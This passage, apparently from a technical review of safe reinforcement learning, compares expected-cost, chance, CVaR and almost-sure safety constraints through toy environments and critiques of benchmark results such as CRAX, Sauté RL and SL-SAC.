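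$$\text{gap in the table} = \text{price} + \text{shortfall}_{\text{strict}} - \text{shortfall}_{\text{loose}}.$$

Suppose the optimal reward is 20 under the looser definition and 17 under the stricter one, and training reaches 18 and 12. The trained rewards in the table differ by 6, but the stricter definition reduces the optimum by only 3. A team that attributed the whole gap to the stricter definition might abandon that definition when it needed a better algorithm. The shortfall between optimal and trained reward can also be negative, because a policy that violates its constraint may earn more than the constrained optimum.

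### The left-right environment

Castellano and colleagues describe an environment small enough to solve by hand, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. "Left" gives one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and "right" ends the episode. The damage is the safety cost, so the return always equals the episode cost. Let the budget be 5.

A policy without a budget state has the same input at every decision, so its probability $q$ of going left is fixed. It goes left exactly $k$ times with probability $q^k(1-q)$, and its mean damage is $q/(1-q)$. The expected-cost constraint allows a mean damage of 5, which gives $q = 5/6$ and a mean reward of 5. This policy exceeds the budget in $(5/6)^6$, or about 33%, of episodes, and the mean damage in its worst 10% of episodes is about 17.6.

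The stricter constraints force $q$ down. A policy with a budget state can instead go left five times and then right.

| Definition, with a budget of 5 | Best $q$ without a budget state | Mean reward without a budget state | Mean reward with a budget state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.83 | 5 | 5 |
| At most a 5% chance of exceeding 5 | 0.61 | 1.5 | no upper limit |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.55 | 1.2 | 5 |
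| Almost-sure | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Without a budget state, any positive $q$ leaves some chance of a sixth unit of damage, so the almost-sure constraint allows only the policy that goes right immediately. Moving from the expected-cost constraint to the almost-sure one then loses 5, the entire reward. The same change loses no reward if there is a budget state. Since the environment and both constraints are the same in both cases, the loss can't be interpreted without specifying what the policy can observe.

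Castellano and colleagues plot the damage per episode for the fixed-probability policy and for the policy that counts to five. They take the wide spread under the first policy as a hint that expected-cost constraints have a shortcoming. But the two policies differ in memory as well as in constraint. Going left exactly five times also satisfies the expected-cost constraint and earns the same mean reward of 5, so that constraint permits the wide spread but doesn't require it. In practice, there is little reason to add a budget state to an expected-cost method, because a policy that depends only on the current state can already reach the best mean reward.

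Their second version of the environment makes the damage random. "Left" still always gives one unit of reward, but it causes damage only 60% of the time. The expected-cost optimum rises to $5/0.6$, or about 8.3. The best reward under the almost-sure constraint now depends on how much the policy remembers:

| What the policy observes | Best almost-sure reward | Price relative to expected cost |
|---|---|---|
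| Only the current state | 0 | 8.3 |
| The number of steps so far | 5 | 3.3 |
| The remaining budget | 8.3 | 0 |

A policy that counts steps has to stop after five steps, because all five might have caused damage. A policy that tracks the remaining budget can continue until it has suffered five units of damage. Random costs alone therefore don't make a stricter definition reduce reward. In this example, each step risks only one unit, and the agent learns the result before it decides again.

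### When memory cannot help

A budget state stops helping when a single unavoidable cost can exceed the whole budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent picks one of two routes at the start. The fast route earns 10 but has a 5% chance of a single cost of 100. The slow route earns 6 and has no cost.

| Definition, with a budget of 25 | Best policy | Mean reward | Price relative to expected cost |
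|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | always fast | 10 | – |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ | fast in half of episodes | 8 | 2 |
| Almost-sure | always slow | 6 | 4 |

Always taking the fast route has a mean cost of 5 but a CVaR of 50, because half of the worst 10% of episodes cost 100. Taking it half as often reduces the CVaR to 25. The remaining budget is always 25 when the agent chooses a route, so knowing it doesn't help the agent, and better training cannot reduce these losses in reward.

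A better sensor could reduce the reward lost by requiring almost-sure safety. If the robot could see in advance when the fast route was dangerous, it would take the slow route in only those 5% of episodes. Its average reward would be 9.8 with zero safety cost, and the loss from the almost-sure requirement would fall from 4 to 0.2.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an optimal policy under an expected-cost constraint can exceed a strict budget by any amount, because a larger cost leaves the mean unchanged if it is proportionally rarer. For example, a cost of 50 with probability 1% has the same mean as a cost of 5,000 with probability 0.01%. The paper gives a similar construction for chance constraints. It also considers tightening the limit on expected cost until the resulting policy obeys the strict budget. In its example, that policy earns no reward, although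 a much better policy also obeys the strict budget. Using this method to estimate the reward lost under the stricter definition would therefore overestimate the loss.

When costs come in whole units, a stricter definition can lower the achievable reward even in a deterministic environment. If the budget in the original left-right environment is 4.5, a policy constrained only on expected cost can go left four times in half of the episodes and five times in the other half, for a mean reward of 4.5. A policy that must stay within the budget almost surely can earn at most 4. In the *ProSh* example, where the best policy also mixes two actions, the stricter definition lowers the reward for the same reason.

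### Reward earned in unsafe episodes

Under the chance constraint, reward in the left-right environment has no upper limit because the policy can go left indefinitely in the 5% of episodes that are allowed to exceed the budget. If episodes ended after 100 steps, the best policy would go left five times in 95% of episodes and 100 times in the rest. Its mean reward would be $0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 100 = 9.75$, and more than half of that would come from the episodes that exceeded the budget.

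The reward lost by tightening a chance constraint may therefore be unwanted reward from unsafe runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* gives an example with two actions. One takes no effort and is always unsafe, and the other takes one unit of effort and is safe half the time. If 25% of runs must be safe, the policy with the least mean effort chooses each action half the time, for a mean of 0.5. If 50% must be safe, the policy has to choose the second action every time, for a mean of 1. The mean effort doubles, although a safe run takes one unit of effort in both cases.

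The same paper simulates a delivery robot that must reach its target safely in at least 60% of runs. Under the standard optimal solution, the robot sometimes abandons the delivery to save effort, and its successful runs use 21.8 units of effort on average. Optimising only the effort of successful runs lowers that average to 19.7. Anyone who reports how much a chance constraint reduces reward should say whether they count the reward from episodes that violate it.

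### Computing both optima

Exact optima can be computed for environments with finitely many states and actions. Standard methods solve the expected-cost problem, and *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) gives an exact linear programme for whole-episode chance constraints over a fixed number of steps.

The chance-constrained problem needs extra memory. If any unsafe step counts as a violation, one bit is enough to record whether the episode has already been unsafe. If a violation means exceeding a budget of 25 and each step costs 0 or 1, there are 27 cases to track (a remaining budget of 0 to 25, or over budget), so an environment with 100 states becomes one with 2,700.

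Dynamic programming needs a grid to handle continuous environments, and the grid introduces errors. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* bounds how much these errors can affect safety. It also runs both dynamic programming and reinforcement learning on a simulated vehicle among obstacles. Solving a small problem both ways is a good way to see the shortfall, because it changes the solver without changing the definition of safety.

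PointGoal1's state includes the position of every object, which makes it far too large for a grid. For benchmarks of this size, it is only realistic to bound the optimal reward under the strict definition. The expected reward of any policy that satisfies this definition is a lower bound, so a good policy from one method can show that another method falls short of the optimum.

### How much a conversion gives away

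Some methods enforce a definition of safety through a conservative approximation, usually a low limit on the mean cost. The approximation also rejects some policies that meet the definition, and the reward lost by rejecting them adds to the reward lost because of the definition itself.

Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and the aim is a chance of at most 1% that an episode contains any unsafe step. A mean limit of 0.01 guarantees this, because

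$$\text{mean cost} = \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \text{mean cost of a violating episode},$$

and a violating episode costs at least 1. But if violating episodes contain 20 unsafe steps on average, the same limit allows violations in only $0.01/20 = 0.05\%$ of episodes, which is 20 times stricter than intended.

Raising the mean limit to 0.2 would fix this only while violations last 20 steps, and a conversion factor measured on one policy is not guaranteed to hold when the policy changes. If the policy learned to leave the hazard after one step, a mean of 0.2 would allow a violation in 20% of episodes.

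Chen and colleagues place the chance constraint between two limits on the mean number of unsafe steps per episode. Over $H$ steps, a mean of at most $\delta$ implies that the probability of any unsafe step is at most $\delta$, which in turn implies a mean of at most $\delta H$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 steps, the two limits are 0.05 and 50, a factor of 1,000 apart. A 2.5% chance constraint implies the usual mean limit of 25, but a policy that meets that limit can still be unsafe in every episode.

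They also bound the reward that the conversion can lose:

$$0 \;\le\; R^*_{\text{chance}} - R^*_{\text{mean}} \;\le\; \lambda^* \delta\, \frac{H-1}{H}.$$

Here $R^*_{\text{chance}}$ is the best reward under the chance constraint, and $R^*_{\text{mean}}$ is the best under the stricter limit on the mean. The optimal penalty weight $\lambda^*$ is the rate at which reward would increase as the required fraction of safe steps is lowered. If $\lambda^*$ is 100, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $H$ is 1,000, the conversion loses at most about 5 units of reward. The bound is useful because it requires solving only the easier problem.

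The bound assumes that the policy can represent any behaviour, and it requires the optimal penalty weight, not the final weight from training. In Chen and colleagues' navigation tests with a flexible policy, the bound shrank as safety rose. It showed no such trend in a second task with a cruder policy, which they attribute to the higher penalty weight that policy needed. A weight from a limited policy therefore reflects that policy's limitations as well as the environment.

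Conversions from the mean to CVaR are similarly loose. If costs can't be negative, the worst 10% of episodes could account for the entire mean, so the CVaR can be up to ten times the mean. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$ through the mean alone, the mean limit must be 2.5. A policy that always costs 20 has a CVaR of 20 and meets the CVaR constraint, but its mean is eight times the converted limit. Keswani and colleagues give the general rule, which bounds the CVaR by the mean limit divided by the tail fraction, plus a term for the critic's error.

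The losses in reward are easy to calculate in the left-right environment without a budget state. The table gives the best mean reward when the agent enforces each target directly or through a conversion.

| Target | Enforced directly | Through a CVaR limit | Through a mean limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ of at most 5 | 1.2 | – | 0.5 |
| At most a 5% chance of exceeding 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

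An episode exceeds the budget of 5 only if it has at least six units of damage, so limiting mean damage to $6 \times 0.05 = 0.3$ is enough to satisfy the chance constraint. The resulting policy exceeds the budget in about 0.015% of episodes, although the constraint permits 5%. Enforcing the constraint with a limit on CVaR keeps three times as much reward as using a limit on the mean, which is consistent with CVaR being a tighter approximation of the chance constraint.

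A loose conversion can mislead in a second way if the experimenter also uses it to measure safety. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows both effects in a numerical example. It compares the exact optimum with a policy trained on the sum of the risks at each step, an upper bound on the risk of the whole episode. That policy gave a worse trade-off than the exact optimum even when the evaluation used the policy's true safety, and it looked worse still when the evaluation used the bound.

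Discounting can make a conversion even looser. Restoring the guarantee would require a limit about 30 times stricter for Mestres and colleagues' humanoid robot and about 2,300 times stricter for their drone.

### Early experiments with probabilistic and cumulative constraints

Chen and colleagues (2023) compared training on the probability of a safe episode with training on the average number of safe steps, which they call a cumulative constraint. They first trained policies on a small map with five obstacles, using a range of fixed penalties, and measured the fraction of safe episodes over 500 trials. Among policies with the same measured safety, those trained on the probability of a safe episode earned more reward.

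That result is unsurprising. If training were perfect, no other policy could have both a higher reward and a higher probability of a safe episode than the policy that maximises reward plus a multiple of that probability. The experiment shows that training on the probability worked well enough to achieve this advantage in practice. A test that measured safety only by the mean number of unsafe steps could have favoured the cumulative method, which would have the advantage on that measure if training were perfect.

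The next task was LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. Its speed had to stay below 0.9 throughout, and the safety threshold was 95%. Without a constraint, 84.3% of episodes were safe. The cumulative method reached 89.0%, and the basic probabilistic method reached 93.3% at a similar return. The version with a critic reached 95.3% at a return close to that of the unconstrained agent.

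These figures don't measure how much reward is lost under either definition. Under the strict conversion, every policy that satisfies the cumulative constraint is safe in at least 95% of episodes, so a result of 89.0% would mean that training failed to satisfy the constraint. If the cumulative method only had to keep 95% of *steps* safe, its target was much looser, which would be enough to explain its lower safety. The description of the experiment gives 95% for both methods but doesn't specify which of these constraints the cumulative method used.

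On two Safety Gym tasks, Chen and colleagues used DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, for the unconstrained and cumulative baselines:

| Method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 safety | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no constraint | 14.79 | 80.59% | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| DDPG-Lagrangian, cumulative | 5.63 | 89.39% | 7.85 | 89.38% |
| Probabilistic, with critic | 6.76 | 94.30% | 14.62 | 99.06% |

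Chen and colleagues attribute the probabilistic method's advantage to their theorem about the optima. The PointGoal1 returns are too noisy to support this, because they differ by about 1 and each has a standard deviation of about 6 across runs. The CarGoal1 returns differ more, but the learning algorithm may have changed along with the constraint, and the theorem applies only to exact optima.

A follow-up paper, *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024), reversed part of this result. Chen and Paternain report that training on whole episodes gives very noisy gradients when episodes are long, and they propose a compromise called GSRL, which rewards the agent at each step only if that step and the previous $N$ steps were all safe. This is the cumulative signal when $N = 0$ and the whole-episode signal when $N$ is as large as possible. They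 tested $N = 5$, a window of six steps, on six tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, another simulated benchmark, with a horizon of 200 and a target of 95% safe episodes. Each cell gives the return and the percentage of safe episodes.

| Task | Single steps | Six-step window | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 374 / 60% | 380 / 87% | 3 / 61% |
| BallCircle | 103 / 63% | 143 / 84% | 18 / 81% |
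| BallReach | 0.93 / 66% | 1.48 / 80% | −0.66 / 76% |
| CarRun | 241 / 56% | 230 / 88% | 71 / 87% |
| CarCircle | 55 / 75% | 64 / 82% | 27 / 96% |
| CarReach | 1.18 / 89% | 1.69 / 88% | 0.01 / 97% |

Only two of the 18 results reach the 95% target, and both used the whole-episode signal. Chen and Paternain prove that the whole-episode constraint has the highest optimal reward of the three constraints when the other two use their safe conversions, but in the experiments it earned the least reward on every task.

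On the first four tasks, the whole-episode signal also produced fewer safe episodes than the six-step window, even though it trains for safe episodes. Its lower reward there reflects a failure to find better policies. On BallRun, it fell short by at least 377, because the six-step window found a safer policy that earned that much more. On CarCircle and CarReach, the whole-episode policies were clearly safer, so the stricter definition may require some of the lost reward, but the experiment can't separate that loss from a failure to find better policies.

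The algorithm as printed adjusts the penalty weight according to the fraction of fully safe episodes, regardless of the window. If the baselines used the same rule, all three columns have the same chance constraint and differ only in the signal that trains the policy. The table would then compare three ways of trying to satisfy one definition of safety, and the six-step window offers the best compromise on most tasks.

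Mestres and colleagues still ran into stalling in November 2026, when they trained directly on the probability. That stalling is also a shortfall, so we don't know how much reward a humanoid or a drone would actually lose under a chance constraint.

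## Checking what a ranking by average cost hides

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst episodes of five standard methods, all of which constrain expected cost. They ran the final policy from each training run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a new layout in each episode and a cost budget of 25. For each run they computed the mean episode cost and the mean cost of the ten highest-cost episodes, which estimates the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$. They call a policy tail-safe if this CVaR estimate is also at most 25.

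### Five methods on three navigation tasks

All five methods ran on PointGoal1. One of them, FOCOPS, keeps each new policy close to the previous one, as CPO does. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Mean of the worst 10% | Mean of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
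| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |

CPO is the safest method by mean cost, but only the fourth by the cost of its worst episodes. Its typical episode has a low cost, and the worst tenth of episodes account for almost three quarters of its total cost. Its low return also means the robot hardly performed the task.

The other four methods also exceed the budget on average, so an ordinary results table would already show them as unsafe. Their problem isn't limited to rare episodes, because the other 90% of episodes also average well above 25.

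On the study's other two navigation tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1, the four results had mean costs of 51 to 87 and returns of at most 11.1. Their costs in the worst tenth of episodes were between 246 and 455, up to 18 times the budget. CPO on PointGoal1 is therefore the only one of these nine results that is safe on average but unsafe in the worst tenth of episodes.

A table that gives the standard deviation across episodes can reveal some of this. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, report a mean cost of 19.4 for CPO on PointGoal1, with a standard deviation of 41.4 over 500 episodes. Since costs can't be negative, at least one episode must have cost

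$$\frac{19.4^2 + 41.4^2}{19.4} \approx 108$$

or more. A standard deviation across training runs, which many papers report instead, doesn't support this calculation.

### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint, in 38 training runs with one random seed each:

- **Feasibility gating** (13 runs). A critic predicts violations. The policy maximises reward where the critic predicts none and reduces the predicted violation elsewhere, much as in RESPO.
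- **Budget state** (4 runs). These runs used the Sauté RL construction with four settings of the budget and the penalty.
- **Tail-driven penalty** (12 runs). SAC-Lagrangian keeps its ordinary cost critic, but a tail statistic of the last ten training episodes sets the penalty weight. When that statistic is the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, it is simply the highest of the ten costs.
- **Quantile critic** (9 runs). The critic predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost for each state and action, and training penalises the highest ones.

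Seventeen PointGoal1 policies had comparable measurements, including one trained without a constraint. None was tail-safe. As the penalties grew stronger, the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130. On PointButton1, the return stayed near zero and the worst tenth had costs between 200 and 420.

At least part of this is a failure of training. On PointGoal1, a robot that never moves has a return of zero and, unless it starts in a hazard, no cost. Staying still is therefore a simple tail-safe policy, yet runs whose return had collapsed still exceeded the tail limit by more than 100. The experiment doesn't show whether a tail-safe policy with a good return exists. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot needs to go, but acknowledge that they didn't isolate the cause.

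### When training can control the tail

The results were better on the velocity tasks, which impose a speed limit. Here Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, a method they adapted from earlier work. It penalises the upper quantiles of predicted cost. During training, it also shifts its actions towards ones that might combine high reward with low cost.

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of the four velocity tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, one run in five narrowly failed, at 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868 and no cost, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 3,255 and a mean cost of 308. On four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor the two Lagrangian baselines produced a tail-safe result.

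The tail-aware penalty doesn't explain OQ-SAC's success, because a version that penalised the mean predicted cost instead was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. That version also had a higher average return on Hopper (1,246 against 877). In single runs, SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both tasks when its limit on mean cost was lowered from 25 to 10 or 5.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that methods control the tail when they can reliably produce episodes that stay within budget and earn a high reward. All of OQ-SAC's 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were within budget, though some of those earned a high return.

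Part of this conclusion follows from arithmetic. If the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 average at most 25, at least one of them is within budget, and so are the 90 episodes with lower costs. Any tail-safe policy must therefore keep at least 91 episodes within budget, so a high mean return has to come mostly from those episodes. The finding describes successful policies but doesn't predict which tasks allow them.

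They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one seed and the same penalty weight throughout:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Mean of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The policy trained with two hazards kept 94% of episodes within budget but still failed badly because the cost in the remaining 6% was so high. More hazards generally made the tail of the cost distribution worse, but no setting was safe, so the experiment didn't find a point at which control becomes possible. With a single hazard, a heavier penalty might have been enough to make the policy safe.

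### How CRAX counts a win

Benchmarks rank methods by such measurements. Tomilin and colleagues released CRAX in June 2026, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 environments. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and tested the final policies over 128 episodes. A method counts as safe in an environment if its mean episode cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins that environment.

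| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Environments where it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is over the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limits expected cost with small policy updates | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between improving reward and reducing cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty weight | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the penalty with a feedback controller | 1 | 79% |
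| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds a budget state | 1 | 25% |

PPO has no safety mechanism, yet it won one level each of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway because its mean cost there was below 25. Those environments are therefore a weak test of how well the other methods handle a constraint. P3O won the hardest level of Spider Lift with a reward of 0.1. In that environment, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. PPO earned 15.6 on the same level, at a mean cost of 135.9. The safe methods all did poorly at the task, and P3O won because it did slightly better than the others.

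The strict cost limit also decides some close contests. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and lost to PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. With the same policies and a limit of 25.5, three of the 24 wins would go to a different method. CRPO would then have five wins instead of three, tying with FOCOPS.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. On the easiest level of Point Push, FOCOPS ranked first with a reward of 64.3. In a separate sweep, a smaller limit on PPO's policy updates raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, at a mean cost of 24.9.

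### Unused budget earns nothing

Under this scoring rule, mean costs of 5 and 24.9 count equally. That suits methods that constrain expected cost, since they may use the whole budget. Suppose another method keeps the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ within 25, and its worst tenth of episodes average five times its mean cost. Its mean cost can then be at most 5, which leaves 20 units unused that the other methods can use to increase reward. It gets the same "safe" mark as they do but probably earns less reward.

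The loss of reward can be large. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. The scoring also doesn't distinguish a method that aims for a lower cost from one that reaches it by accident in training. On the middle level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. PPO-Lagrangian's low cost may have been such an accident.

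PPO-Sauté's poor score reflects the benchmark's settings at least as much as the definition of safety the method was designed for. Its mean cost on the easiest level of Point Goal was 94, so it failed even the looser test. The benchmark used a discount of 0.99 for the budget state, which makes unused budget grow if the implementation follows Sauté RL's original update. At a discount of 0.999, the cost on that task fell to 0.2 and the reward to −0.6. Tomilin and colleagues call PPO-Sauté the most sensitive method they tested.

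### A tail-aware method judged by its mean

The February 2026 evaluation of Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC) has a related problem. Keswani and colleagues trained SL-SAC and one baseline, WCSAC, to limit the mean cost of the worst half of outcomes. The other four baselines in the main table were Lagrangian and PID methods, which limit expected cost. All six methods had a cost limit of 25. The table reports only mean return and mean cost, from 30 test episodes per policy over five seeds.

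The main result is that SL-SAC had the lowest average cost in seven of ten tasks, counting a tie with WCSAC at zero. Its stricter target would lower the average even if the algorithm were no better. If the worst half of episodes averages 25, the overall average can be between 12.5 and 25, depending on the other half, while a baseline that uses its whole budget averages 25.

The reward column is biased in the opposite direction. By the usual rule, SL-SAC had the highest return among the safe methods on four tasks, all velocity tasks, while a baseline that limits expected cost had the highest on all four navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, for example, a PID baseline earned 16.35 at a mean cost of 17.40, and SL-SAC earned 11.04 at 16.93. SL-SAC may have traded reward for lower costs in its worst episodes, but the paper doesn't report those costs.

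Some of the velocity results are good evidence for the algorithm. On the Ant task, SL-SAC had a reward of 3,104 at a mean cost of 3.57, compared with 1,707 at 13.68 for SAC-Lagrangian. A stricter target can't raise the best achievable reward, so better training must explain the gain. SL-SAC also differs from the baselines in how it trains its reward critics.

The best test of the definition itself is an ablation by Keswani and colleagues that varied only the size of the tail, from the worst 20% of outcomes to all of them. Smaller tails lowered the average cost, and returns stayed competitive. But Keswani and colleagues still measured safety by the average cost.

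The mean cost over the worst half of episodes can also hide rare failures. A policy with a cost of 250 in 5% of episodes and zero in the rest has a mean cost of 25 over its worst half, so it would just meet SL-SAC's target, but its mean cost over the worst tenth is 125. If a method trains on the worst half, its paper should therefore report the mean cost over that half, and over a smaller tail as well if rare failures matter.

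### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

Final scores also omit the harm done during training. On the easiest level of CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, P3O finished within the cost limit of 25, but its excess over that limit, averaged across the whole of training, was more than 25.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of how long an agent stays unsafe without a break while it is training. They call it EMCC, for expected maximum consecutive cost steps, and compute it as follows:

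1. For each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each rollout, the batch of episodes collected between updates.
3. Average the results over one third of training, or average only the highest of them.

Their example shows two paths with similar total costs. One has a run of eight unsafe steps, and the other never has more than three in a row. They argue that long runs do more harm than occasional unsafe steps and teach the agent less about where the boundary is.

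They tested the measure on Circle2D, a small environment in which an agent has 50 steps to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden region. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC had the same average cost per training step, 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which correspond to runs of about 10 and 25 steps. By this measure, CPO explored more safely. WCSAC's final policy, however, had a lower mean cost, 0.01 compared with 8.28 for CPO, which was above the limit of 5.

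A low EMCC can also come from a policy that is consistently unsafe for a short time. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest value in that last third, 0.19, because it drove straight through the forbidden region. Its final policy was unsafe for nine of the 50 steps per episode (18%). Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which reveals such policies.

Comparisons between types of algorithm need more care because their rollouts contain different numbers of episodes. On Circle2D, each rollout contained ten episodes for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian but only one for the SAC-based methods. The highest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value, so the measure is biased against CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO still scored lower than WCSAC, which makes that result more convincing. On PointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.58 and SAC-Lagrangian scored 0.21, but TRPO-Lagrangian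 collected 20 episodes at a time, so batch size may explain part of the difference.

The longest run of consecutive unsafe steps is just as easy to record for a finished policy. It distinguishes 40 brief contacts from one contact lasting 40 steps, which can have the same episode cost. A single safe step resets the count, so this measure should supplement the total cost, not replace it.

### Where mean cost is the right measure

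Most methods constrain expected cost, and the mean shows whether they met that constraint. Liu and colleagues, for example, train their method and its main baselines to keep expected cost within a limit, and report the mean at limits of 25, 15 and 5. The mean is also easier to estimate than the cost of the worst episodes, because it uses every test episode, while an average over the worst tenth of 100 episodes uses only ten.

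A lower mean cost isn't always better. Liu and colleagues highlight the two lowest mean costs on each task, even when those costs are well below the limit. On PointGoal1, their SAC-SGPC earned a reward of 25.6 at a cost of 12.6, and the baseline CVPO earned 26.8 at a cost of 24.9. CVPO did better under the constraint they state, because both methods met it and CVPO earned more reward.

Mean cost also fits harms that add up across episodes, such as wear, electricity use or repair bills. The earlier policy, which costs 0 in 80% of episodes and 120 in the rest, has a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 48. Over 1,000 independent episodes, its total cost averages 24,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,500, or 6% of the mean. An operator who pays one maintenance bill for all 1,000 episodes can plan with the mean and ignore the variation between episodes.

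The same reasoning fails if each episode has its own supply. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative constraints with an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Energy left over from one trip can't rescue a car that runs out on another, so this resource constraint has to hold on every trip, and a limit on the mean would be the wrong definition.

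The mean cost is sometimes enough to determine whether a result is safe in the tail. With a budget of 25, a mean above 25 rules out tail safety, and a mean of at most 2.5 guarantees it at $\alpha = 0.1$. A mean between 2.5 and 25 is compatible with either outcome. Six of the averages in Tetteh and Fleming's main tables fall in this range. The worst-tenth cost is within the budget for the three from velocity tasks and above it for the three from navigation tasks.

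## Checking what happens when average-cost methods are held to a stricter definition

Judging methods by mean cost puts the stricter ones at a disadvantage, while judging them by single episodes disadvantages methods designed to limit average cost. Two sets of experiments compare average-cost methods with a stricter one. Sauté RL (2022) gave every method the same budget and looked at individual episodes. SB-TRPO (December 2025, revised 2026) instead set the baselines' limit on mean cost to zero.

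### Sauté RL against methods that constrain the mean

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested the policies over 100 episodes per seed. Their box plots show the median, quartiles and outliers of the episode cost, with a dashed line at the budget. These plots suit an almost-sure constraint because every episode above the line is a failure. However, 500 episodes can't show that the probability of exceeding the budget is zero.

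In the double pendulum task, the agent balances two linked poles for up to 200 steps, with a cost budget of 40. The cost of each step depends on the angle of the first pole and is 0.5 when that pole is upright, so 80 steps of perfect balance use up the budget. Sootla and colleagues deliberately built in this conflict between the task and safety. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO met the limit on average, but their episode costs varied widely because they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté performed best overall, and the 95th percentile of its episode costs was just under 40.

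Reward and cost rise together in the task, as they do in the left-right environment. In one setting, Sauté earned a mean return of 79 at a mean cost of 38, so the budget state again let the policy use nearly all of its budget.

The other tasks were reacher, in which a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region, and a Safety Gym task with a hazard near the goal. The budgets were 10 and 20. Sootla and colleagues collected these figures during training, with the Point robot in Safety Gym:

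| Method | Reacher: mean cost | Reacher: 99th percentile | Safety Gym: mean cost | Safety Gym: 99th percentile | Safety Gym: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 18.2 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 55.1 | 2.89 |
| CPO | 10.0 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 58.0 | 2.93 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.4 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 55.1 | 2.96 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ | 7.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 33.0 | 2.90 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.77 |

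The choice of budget explains much of Sauté's large apparent safety advantage over CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on the Safety Gym task. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of TRPO without a constraint. The unconstrained policy therefore already satisfied the expected-cost constraint, so CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian did not need to change it. Their 99th-percentile costs were high, which a constraint on expected cost allows.

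The CVaR baseline was supposed to keep the mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes within a limit of 20. It failed, because its 99th percentile cost was 33, which means the worst 1% of episodes averaged at least 33. Sootla and colleagues conclude from these results that approximating an almost-sure constraint with CVaR can leave a significant number of outliers, but a policy that met the limit would have exceeded the budget in less than 1% of episodes.

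Sauté wasn't perfectly safe on this task either. At most 1% of its episodes had any cost, but the mean cost across all episodes was 0.19, so those few must have averaged at least 19. Sootla and colleagues report that a few episodes went over budget.

### Separating the definition from the other changes

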